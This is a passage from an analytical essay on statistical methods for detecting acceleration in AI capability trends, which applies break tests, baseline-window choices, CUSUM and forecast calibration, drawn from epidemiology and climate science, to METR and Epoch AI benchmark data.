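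Donald Andrews published a correction for this in 1993. His test calculates *F* for every date in the middle part of the series, takes the largest value and compares it with the largest value expected if there were no break. In the simplest case, with one parameter and plenty of data, the 5% cutoff rises from about 3.8 to nearly 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to series with several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than the search alone would be expected to.

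Epoch AI's figures allow a rough version of this correction. The bend removes about 42% of the squared error, which gives an *F* of about 10. If someone had named April 2024 beforehand, the 5% cutoff would be 4.6, and a steady trend would produce such a large value only about 0.7% of the time. Allowing for the search raises the cutoff to about 9.5 and the probability to about 4%. The bend still passes, but only just. (These figures assume evenly spaced results with independent, normally distributed errors. Frontier records meet that assumption only loosely.)

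New data make a fairer test, since nobody could have chosen the date of the change to fit them. When Epoch AI's study ended, the highest score was 154.0, set by Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Over the nine and a half months until GPT-6 Astra, the old pace would have added about 7 points and the new pace about 12. Astra scored 166, 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The two scores come from different editions of the index, so the close match is partly luck, but a return to the old pace would have been easy to notice.

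### METR's doubling times

METR's estimates show how much a trend can depend on its starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time from three starting dates.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
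| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Each later start gives faster growth on both sets of tasks, whereas steady exponential growth would make the rows roughly the same. This pattern fits a single speedup in 2024 as well as a gradual one, because the row that starts in 2023 mixes slower and faster years in either case. The last row is the least certain. It covers the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

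Some of the difference comes from the tasks. METR had not re-tested the models from before 2023, so the doubling time for the full series hardly changed. But the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the two sets of models mostly overlap. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

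Later figures are similar. Poleg, who charts the results file behind METR's research, puts the doubling time with models up to April 2026 at about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. Both figures include the March correction, in which METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons by more than those of older ones. The correction lowered some recent results by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

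Errors in the time horizons generally affect the trend's level more than its slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, and on a logarithmic chart the line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with the length of the task would make the slope wrong too. This would happen, for example, if METR's more skilled programmers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

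The scale could also have shaped the apparent speedup. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI models. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easy range between March 2023 (GPT-4) and December 2024 (o1), so some of the rapid growth of 2024 may have required little improvement. By the same reasoning, the gains of 2025 required more improvement than the doubling times suggest, so correcting the scale might move the acceleration later instead of removing it.

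Another objection is that the trend may hold for the tests but not for real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but the finding fits Epoch AI's warning about tasks that a computer can't check, and METR's results in November. One of METR's new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

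### Three months in spring 2026

By early 2026, most analysts accepted that progress had sped up in 2024, but that spring they were debating whether it was speeding up again. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed about two months later. Todd thought this felt like an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

The structural-break tests help little here because they leave out dates near the end of a series, where too few results follow to determine a new slope. Suppose an index has a scatter of 2 points around its trend, and three new records arrive over three months. A slope fitted to those three alone has a standard error of about 11 points a year, so a doubling of the pace from 15 points a year to 30 would be a change of only 1.3 standard errors. Ten records over a full year would reduce the standard error to 2 points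 a year and make the doubling unmistakable. Andrews later devised a test for the end of a series, which compares the latest residuals with those from earlier stretches of the same length. With about twenty records, though, there are so few stretches to compare that even the most extreme is only about a one-in-twenty event.

The measures also seemed to give different results for Mythos. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. An outside estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index, about 161, put it roughly on trend. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more programming and autonomous work. A commenter said that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which the outside estimate had converted to Epoch AI's scale to include other companies' models. If the commenter is right, much of the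 difference came from the choice of baseline, because Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the industry's trend.

This supports one of Todd's four explanations, that Mythos was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, while Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored 154.0. At the recent pace, that gap put Anthropic about three months behind. Closing it would account for most of the four extra months of progress.

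Todd's second explanation was that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times the size. Few companies can repeat such an increase every few months. He found these two explanations the most plausible, but couldn't exclude the others.

The third explanation was that models were acquiring general skills in planning and correcting their own errors. On this view, a model that can manage a project lasting several weeks should soon manage one lasting months, so time horizons should grow faster than exponentially. A commenter replied that junior programmers who handle such projects well can't necessarily plan and lead a very large one over several years. This seems a strong objection to the idea that long projects need no new skills, but it doesn't show that models will acquire those skills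 slowly.

The last explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. On average, they estimated that Mythos made them 4 times as productive. Todd thought 1.6 times was more realistic, citing similar estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the AI Futures team. Because research also needs computing power, he calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would raise the overall pace of progress to only about 1.2 times what it was. Making six months of progress in two would require tripling the pace. If the same relationship held at higher levels, researchers would have to be about 17 times as productive as before, far more than even their own estimate of 4.

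Todd listed results that would help settle the question, including Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability and whether the next one or two major models beat the trend on Epoch AI's index. The time horizon gave little support for a new acceleration, since adding Mythos to AISI's fit of METR's results barely changed the doubling time. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September both scored close to the existing trend.

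In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that Mythos was a one-time step up with no change in slope. METR was also able to include the scores of models Anthropic hadn't released, which made that reading much harder to defend.

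## False alarms, missed gains and how the baseline window changes both

Even if AI improved at a steady pace, some results would land above the cutoff by luck. The exceedance rate is the share of results that cross the cutoff, and we can learn little from an alarm until we know what that rate would be under steady progress. If results are normally distributed around an exactly known trend, 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations above it. With a cutoff there, ten alarms in a hundred results would need explaining, but two would be ordinary.

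### How often a steady trend sets off the alarm

In practice the analyst has to estimate the trend from the results in the reference period. A new result can therefore land far from the line because the result was lucky or because the line is wrong. For a straight line fitted to *n* results at times *tᵢ*, whose average is *t̄*, the typical distance at a later time *t* is the standard deviation of the scatter multiplied by

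$$\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

The 1 stands for the scatter of the new result, and 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows as the new result gets further from the middle of the reference period.

For eight evenly spaced results at times 1 to 8, the average time is 4.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 42. The standard deviation of the prediction error for the next result, at time 9, is √(1 + 0.125 + 0.482), or 1.27, times that of the scatter. A cutoff of two standard deviations of scatter is therefore only 1.58 standard deviations of prediction error, so a result that follows the steady trend exceeds it 5.7% of the time instead of 2.3%. For a result four steps ahead, at time 12, the factor is 1.57 and the false alarm rate is 10%.

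| Results in the reference period | False alarms, one step ahead | False alarms, four steps ahead | One step ahead, scatter also estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 23% | 17% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The middle columns apply when the analyst knows the true size of the scatter. The last column is more realistic, because the analyst usually has to estimate it from the same few results.

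Multiplying the cutoff by the factor brings the false alarm rate back to 2.3% if the scatter is known, but it also makes the rule miss more real gains. If the analyst knew the trend exactly, a cutoff of two standard deviations would catch a jump of three standard deviations 84% of the time. With eight reference results and a corrected cutoff of 2.54 standard deviations, the rule catches the same jump 64% of the time.

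Ho and colleagues measured the false alarm rate of a rule for detecting acceleration in AI capabilities. They simulated models whose capabilities rose along a straight line until the slope suddenly doubled, and benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. Using only the benchmark scores, their program estimated the capabilities, fit a line with one bend to the frontier models and raised an alarm if the slope had risen enough. With moderate noise, it caught the doubling within two or three months. But when they ran it on data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

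If there were a 10% chance that progress had really sped up, and the rule always detected a real speedup, only 23% of alarms would be correct at a 38% false alarm rate. Even at a 14% false alarm rate, more than half of alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems about right.

Noise affected detection time more than any other factor tested. Detection took about four times as long at four times the normal noise as at half the normal noise. It was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated, which is roughly what would happen if one company sped up and the others didn't. On the real data, the program found the April 2024 bend, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That was below the cutoff of 2, so a speedup that most analysts now accept would not have set off the alarm.

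### What a long reference period misses

A long reference period includes old conditions, and if progress was fast then, the rule misses new speedups. The longest available period is therefore not always the best choice, even though it looks best in the table.

Suppose an index gained 20 points a year for two years, then 10 points a year for two more, and the pace now returns to 20. The new pace is double that of the previous two years, so a rate-ratio cutoff of 1.5 would flag it. The same cutoff would not flag it with a four-year baseline, which averages 15 points a year and gives a ratio of only 1.33.

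Health officials face this problem when a disease is in decline, because a threshold based on years with more cases can be so high that a new outbreak grows for some time before crossing it. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested detection rules on records from northwestern Ethiopia. Some rules set their thresholds from five or six years of past cases, and others from as little as seven weeks. The study identified the real outbreaks with hindsight, using the full seven and a half years of data, but tested each rule using only the data available up to the week being judged. This is a fairer test than analysts of AI trends have usually run.

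### The jump at the edge of the base period

Climate scientists often count how many days a year are warmer than the 90th percentile of a base period, typically thirty years long. Zhang, Hegerl, Zwiers and Kenyon (2005) used simulations to find a flaw in this method. When they set the threshold from the first 30 years of a simulated 60-year record, the exceedance rate was 10% in those years and 11% afterwards, according to the slide *Some simple indices not so simple*. In a draft on the same problem, Hegerl, Zhang and Zwiers describe artificial jumps at the beginning and end of the base period, which make such counts unsuitable for detecting climate change.

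The jump arises because the threshold reflects chance variation in the years used to set it. Suppose the threshold is the third-highest of twenty readings, so that two of them, or 10%, lie above it. If the climate hasn't changed, a new reading is equally likely to take any of the 21 possible places in the ranking. Three of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of exceeding it is 3/21, or 14%. If the threshold is the 21st-highest of 200 readings, 10% of them still lie above it, but a new reading has only a 10.4% chance of doing so. A longer base period therefore nearly removes the jump.

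The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who flags every half-year in which AI gained more than in any of the previous eight. If the gains are independent and their distribution hasn't changed, the evaluator will flag one half-year in nine by chance.

A fitted line produces an even larger jump. With eight reference results and a cutoff of two standard deviations, the eighth result crosses the cutoff only 0.4% of the time, because the fit includes that result and is pulled towards it. The ninth crosses it 5.7% of the time. An analyst who compared how often results crossed the cutoff during and after the reference period could easily mistake that thirteenfold rise for a speedup.

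Hegerl and colleagues' remedy is a form of bootstrap, a method that reuses the data many times. It replaces one year of the base period with a copy of another, calculates the threshold and counts how many days of the removed year exceed it. It repeats this with a copy of each remaining year and averages the counts. Every base year is then compared with thresholds calculated without it, as later years are, so the jump disappears. The rate may still be slightly above 10%, but it is the same inside and outside the base period. For AI trends, the simplest equivalent is to judge each past result against a line fitted without it.

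Even a correct threshold can mislead anyone who compares exceedance rates over time. *On the effect of reference periods on trends in percentile-based extreme temperature indices* (Dunn and Morice, 2022) examines why the same kind of record seems to behave differently under different reference periods. Such an effect can arise even when temperatures are normally distributed. If temperatures rise by half a standard deviation, the share of days above the old 90th percentile goes from 10% to 22%. If they rise by the same amount again, it goes to 39%. An analyst who keeps the old base period sees an increase of 17 percentage points over the second stretch, while one who resets it after the first stretch sees an increase of 12. A growing number of benchmarks above their old trends is therefore weak evidence that progress is still speeding up.

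### Fixed and shifting baselines at sea

Marine biologists disagree about whether the baseline should move. Researchers usually define a marine heatwave as at least five days when the sea is warmer than the 90th percentile for that time of year, based on a fixed reference period such as 1982 to 2011. As the oceans warm, a fixed threshold leads to a nearly permanent heatwave, which researchers call saturation.

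Amaya (2023) argues for defining marine heatwaves against a baseline that shifts with the climate, because fishing fleets and coastal communities can respond differently to slow warming than to a sudden hot spell. Forecasts using a fixed baseline put large parts of the ocean above the heatwave threshold by 2100, while those using a shifting baseline show subtler changes, and only in some regions. A reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, objects that a shifting baseline can't show the growing risk from climate change and would give the false impression that extremes had hardly changed.

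Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, in *Baseline matters*, tested both approaches on simulated sea temperatures that warmed by 3°C over 200 years, slowly at first and then faster. The shifting baseline used the previous thirty years. Its 90th-percentile threshold should have been exceeded on 10% of days, but the rate was about 15% in 1931 and rose to about 20% by 2100, because each year was warmer than the years that set its threshold. A 15% rate was therefore not evidence of an unusual year. Removing the warming trend first brought the rate back to 10% when the researchers subtracted a curve that matched the warming, but subtracting a straight line produced spurious changes in the number of heatwaves.

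Of the first 100 studies that Smith and colleagues found in a search, 96 used only a fixed baseline. They think the right baseline depends on the purpose. A coral that can't adapt to warmer water faces a risk that depends on the old climate, so a fixed baseline suits it best. A shifting baseline is better for microbes that evolve within weeks. Similarly, an AI company that revises its security every year needs a shifting baseline to tell whether progress has exceeded what last year's plans allowed for. A fixed baseline is better for a law written for the models of 2024, because the law doesn't adapt as models improve.

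They also describe ways to limit saturation without moving the baseline, such as adding higher categories, each a further multiple of the distance between the average temperature and the 90th percentile. The World Meteorological Organization recommends a new thirty-year reference period every decade, but also asks for results against 1961–1990 so that scientists can follow long-term change.

### Keeping an outbreak out of its own baseline

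Disease surveillance has to react within days, so it uses much shorter reference periods. *The bioterrorism preparedness and response Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS)* (Hutwagner, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) describes methods for quickly spotting unusual changes in health data. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* explains the system's three rules, C1, C2 and C3. C1 raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. C2 uses the same threshold, but its seven-day baseline ends three days ago, leaving a two-day gap. C3 keeps that gap and adds up the excess over the last three days, so several moderately high counts can together trigger an alarm.

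An invented outbreak shows why the gap matters. A clinic sees 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 8 and 10 patients on seven ordinary days, then 13, 14 and 15 as an infection spreads. C1's cutoffs for those last three days are 13.9, 15.6 and 17.1, so it never raises an alarm. The cutoff rises faster than the number of patients because each high count raises both the average and the standard deviation. On the third day of the outbreak, C2 still uses the seven ordinary days, so its cutoff is 13.9 and the count of 15 triggers an alarm.

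Both rules give more false alarms than a cutoff of three standard deviations suggests. If daily counts were independent and normally distributed, this cutoff would give one false alarm in 740 days if the average and standard deviation were known, but one in 65 if they were estimated from seven days. *FluBreaks* tested the rules on Google's estimates of flu activity, using cutoffs of 3, 5, 7 and 9 standard deviations and reference periods of four and eight weeks. Short periods have the advantage that the flu season doesn't change much within them.

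For nearly two decades, England and Wales ran a system, known as the Farrington method, that fits a regression to past weekly counts of each infection. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues revised it in *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems* to reduce false reports. The method leaves out the most recent weeks so that a current outbreak can't raise its own threshold, and gives less weight to past outbreaks so that they don't raise later thresholds. The new version greatly reduced the number of alarms while maintaining good overall performance, and was sometimes more sensitive.

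Comparisons of these methods have reached different conclusions. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, the three EARS rules were considerably worse at avoiding false alarms, while the improved Farrington method did best both at avoiding them and at raising alarms on outbreak days. Another method, RAMMIE, typically detected outbreaks two or three days sooner, partly because it didn't smooth the data with moving totals. But *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found that the improved Farrington method missed most outbreaks, and that methods sensitive enough to catch most of them produced too many false alarms for staff to investigate. The tests used different simulated outbreaks and settings, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a method that does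 well on one dataset may do poorly on another.

### Why AI is a harder case

EARS loses almost no precision when there is a gap between the baseline and the day being tested, because it compares that day's count with an average and doesn't extrapolate a slope. An average that ended three days ago is as precise as one that ended yesterday. AI capability has a steep trend, so a gap means extrapolating further, which makes the prediction less precise. If an analyst with eight evenly spaced results skips the next three before testing, the false alarm rate rises from 5.7% to 10% unless the analyst also raises the cutoff.

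The shortage of data makes this worse, because nobody can check against past cases how often a rule for AI would have been right. The Epoch index has gained about four frontier records a year and shows one well-supported acceleration. By comparison, a thirty-year temperature record has about 11,000 days, and a health agency can test its rules on many past outbreaks.

Companies also choose when to release models. A health agency can usually count on a report every week, so a week with few cases is informative. But when no AI model appears for four months, progress may have stalled, or a company may be holding back a strong model for safety tests. Releases also tend to come in clusters. Eight models released within four months give a much less precise estimate of the yearly pace than eight spread over two years, and the last term of the prediction-error formula accounts for this. But the formula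 assumes that the random errors in the results are independent, which is doubtful when several models come from the same company or share a training method.

Benchmarks also aren't independent of the models they measure, because AI developers can train models for popular benchmarks and researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies had reported with benchmarks whose results they hadn't. Models looked slightly more capable on the first group, but the difference was no larger than chance could plausibly produce. This is mildly reassuring, though a test on 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

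An analyst tracking AI progress should still keep a suspected capability gain out of the baseline it is compared with, and check how often the rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but has no reason to copy a seven-day window or a cutoff of three standard deviations.

### Choosing the cutoff by its costs

Two standard deviations is an arbitrary cutoff. A better one would weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of noticing a real gain late.

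Suppose an evaluator checks an index once a quarter, and the random error in each quarter's result is independent of the error in the others. A real jump comes after 20 quiet quarters on average, and it raises all later results by two standard deviations of prediction error.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations | False alarms in 20 quiet quarters | Average delay after a real jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 quarters |
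| 2 | 0.5 | 1 quarter |
| 3 | 0.03 | 5.3 quarters |

If an alarm only leads to a few days of extra tests, but delay leaves hospitals exposed to new attacks, each quarter of delay might do five times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm from the three cutoffs is then equivalent to 3.6, 5.5 and 26.5 false alarms, so 1.5 is best. If an alarm would instead halt a company's research, a false one might do as much harm as 20 quarters of delay. The totals are then equivalent to 27, 10 and 6 quarters of delay, so the highest cutoff is best.

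These estimates of how bad a missed gain is relative to a false alarm are guesses, and people will argue about them more than about the statistics. Writing them down still helps, because anyone who chooses a cutoff has implicitly chosen such an estimate. An evaluator can also use two cutoffs, a low one that starts more testing and a high one that triggers expensive measures.

### Adding up small surprises

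A rule that judges each result separately ignores a series of results that are all slightly too high. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule adds them up. It starts at zero and after each result calculates

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here *z* is the result's distance from the baseline in standard deviations and *k* is an allowance for ordinary luck. The rule raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a run of weak results can't offset later gains.

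In this invented series, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4.

| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The alarm comes at the ninth result, although no single result was even two standard deviations above the baseline.

With these settings, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 340 results when the trend is steady, and it takes about eight results to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A rule that tests each result separately, with a cutoff chosen to give equally few false alarms, takes about 25. For a jump of three standard deviations, the single-result rule is slightly faster, averaging fewer than two results while CUSUM averages slightly more than two.

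*Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) tested CUSUM on the errors of a model that predicted the number of disease cases. CUSUM did significantly better than the surveillance methods C1, C2 and C3 in every scenario tested.

At about four frontier records a year, a wait of eight results lasts two years, which is too slow for AI. Lowering *h* to 2 cuts the wait to between four and five results, or roughly a year, and gives a false alarm about once every 39 results, or nearly ten years. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an alarm that only leads to further tests.

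The main weakness of CUSUM is that it also adds up errors in the baseline. If the baseline is half a standard deviation too low, every result looks half a standard deviation too good, an error as large as the whole allowance *k*. With *h* at 4, false alarms then come about every 27 results instead of every 340. An error in the slope is worse, because the excess keeps growing. Errors of this size are quite likely when the baseline is fitted to only eight reference results, so a CUSUM alarm may mean only that the original trend was poorly estimated.

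### Watching many benchmarks at once

Watching more benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. If each benchmark has a 2.3% false alarm rate per check and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 21% for ten benchmarks and 61% for the 41 in one version of the Epoch index. An evaluator who checked all 41 four times a year would get nearly four false alarms a year on average.

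A journalist who looks for the most impressive chart is in the same position. With 41 independent benchmarks and no change in pace, there is a 50% chance that the most surprising result will be at least 2.1 standard deviations above its trend, and it would look like a break in the trend if reported alone.

Disease agencies deal with this on a much larger scale. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* began with 2,304 diseases, 959 of which had enough cases for an alarm to be possible. The rarest of these had the lowest false alarm rates but produced the most false alarms, because there were so many of them. Someone who watches hundreds of narrow AI benchmarks should likewise expect many false alarms in total, even if each benchmark rarely produces one.

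The simplest correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of benchmarks. For 41 benchmarks, this raises the cutoff from 2 to about 3.3 standard deviations, so a real jump of 3 standard deviations on one of them would be missed about 60% of the time.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* used it to monitor many regions for disease. Suppose an evaluator watches ten benchmarks and accepts that 10% of alarms may be false. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed if the trend had not changed. The usual procedure ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 1%, the second with 2% and so on. It then flags every benchmark up to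 the last one whose probability is within its limit. If the four smallest probabilities are 0.4%, 1.1%, 2.5% and 3.5%, and the other six exceed their limits, it flags four benchmarks. Dividing the 10% equally would give every benchmark a limit of 1% and flag only the first.

AI benchmark results are not independent, because the same new model is tested on most of the benchmarks. If that model is good at following instructions, it may do better than expected on twenty tests at once. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but more of them occur in the same month and seem to confirm one another. An index that combines the benchmarks gives a single alarm, but it can hide a dangerous gain in one field. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks would do better to name a few relevant tests in advance than to watch every benchmark or rely on one overall number.

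### Asking for a second result

Marine heatwave researchers ignore hot spells shorter than five days, and AI evaluators could similarly wait until two results in a row cross the cutoff. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* describes how health officials there set a standard for the start of a flu epidemic by combining warnings from the EARS rules. One of the standard's conditions paired a C1 warning with the values that followed.

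If two results in a row had to cross the threshold, and each independently had a 2.3% chance of crossing by luck, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 1,900. But both results are compared with the same fitted line, and if the line is too low for one, it is probably too low for the other. The second result is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. With eight reference results and a cutoff of two standard deviations, the true chance of a false alarm is about 1.4%, or 1 in 70.

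Waiting for a second result also delays detection of real gains. After a real gain of two standard deviations, each new result has a 50% chance of crossing the cutoff. A rule that needs one crossing takes two results on average, while a rule that needs two in a row takes six. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 standard deviations reduces the six to about 3.5, but a single-result rule with the same false alarm rate would take about 3.8. Against ordinary scatter, then, waiting for a second result is hardly better than raising the cutoff.

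A second result is more useful against one-off mistakes, such as a scoring error or a model that was trained on the answers. These mistakes can produce scores so high that no reasonable cutoff would exclude them. The second result helps more when it is more independent of the first. AISI found that models from two companies had beaten its cyber trend, which was better evidence than two versions of one model would have been. Both models were tested on the same tasks, though, so a flaw in the tasks could have affected both.

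A new frontier record is especially weak evidence that the previous record was a real jump above the trend. Suppose a model scores 3 points above a trend of 15 points a year through luck alone. The next record has to beat that score, so if it comes within about ten weeks, before the trend catches up, it must also be above the trend. Retesting the first model on new questions avoids this problem, and so does checking the next strong model's score whether or not it sets a record.

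## Forecasters' predictions as the baseline

All the rules so far take their baseline from past results, but a forecast can replace the fitted trend. A forecaster records a probability distribution for a result on a future date. When that date comes, the analyst finds the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as high as the actual one.

### From a forecast to a probability

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then about five hours. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher median in case progress had sped up.

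Three percentiles don't determine the rest of the distribution. If the part above her median was normal on a logarithmic scale, she gave 100 hours or more a chance of about 0.9%, which is a surprisal of 6.7 bits. A thicker-tailed t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same median and 80th percentile gives a chance of 3.6%, or 4.8 bits. Nothing she wrote favours either distribution, so anyone who wants to measure large surprises should also ask forecasters for a 95th or 99th percentile.

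Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. This was about double the value implied by steady exponential growth from five hours in mid-January to the forecast 24 hours at the end of December. The estimate did not strictly contradict the forecast, which was only about December. But Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving a value for each quarter. They also need a test that can reliably measure the values they predict. About three-quarters of Cotra's distribution lay above 16 hours, where METR considered its measurements unreliable.

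An analyst with several forecasters can use a typical forecaster's distribution as the baseline or pool all of their distributions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of AI experts in which individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variance in forecasts. The pooled distribution's standard deviation is then √2, or about 1.4, times a typical member's. If the two distributions have the same centre, a result two standard deviations above it for a typical member is only 1.4 above it for the pool. If both are also normal, the probability of a result at least that high rises from 2.3% to 7.9%.

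### Counting the misses

A single surprise may only mean that the forecaster was unlucky. With a set of forecasts, the analyst can check how often results fall outside the stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain the result 80% of the time. If the forecaster considered results above and below the interval equally likely, 10% of results should land above it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% intervals.

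| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
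| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, so the last column may still reflect the lower figure.)

Altogether, 702 of the 906 intervals, or 77%, contained the outcome, which is close to the share that should have. But the intervals covered only seven outcomes, so they were not independent tests. Coverage was much lower on the revenue question, where 47 of the 111 intervals missed because AI companies grew faster than nearly anyone expected. Such low coverage would be almost impossible for well-calibrated forecasters if those 111 intervals were independent, but they all concerned the same number.

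Even the seven are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate strongly with those on the three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five depend on the same general ability. One new training method could therefore push all five above a forecaster's intervals. If the errors were independent, the chance that three or more of the five results would land above well-calibrated 80% intervals would be just under 1%. If the errors are normal and have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, it is about 7%. In general, if the misses on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much evidence as

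$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the intervals were useful. A forecaster could get 80% coverage by giving the whole possible range on four questions out of five and an interval on the fifth so narrow that it almost certainly misses.

Yes-or-no forecasts work in much the same way. In January 2026, Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she put at about 20%, so she expected about five successes. When she scored them on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), also on Planned Obsolescence, AI had clearly managed two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, making a simple visual novel and producing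 research worthy of a top mathematics journal, but nobody had got it to organise a wedding, which was also on the list.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If each task's chance of being completed was the same every month, she should have expected between three and four successes by mid-August, about what she got. Her estimate therefore rests more on how far ahead of her predictions AI was in mathematics than on the number of successes. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

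### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known case of forecasters underestimating AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people predict a long list of outcomes and try to persuade one another. They included specialists in the risks under discussion and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute published the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four questions were about AI test performance, and the table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results.

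| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
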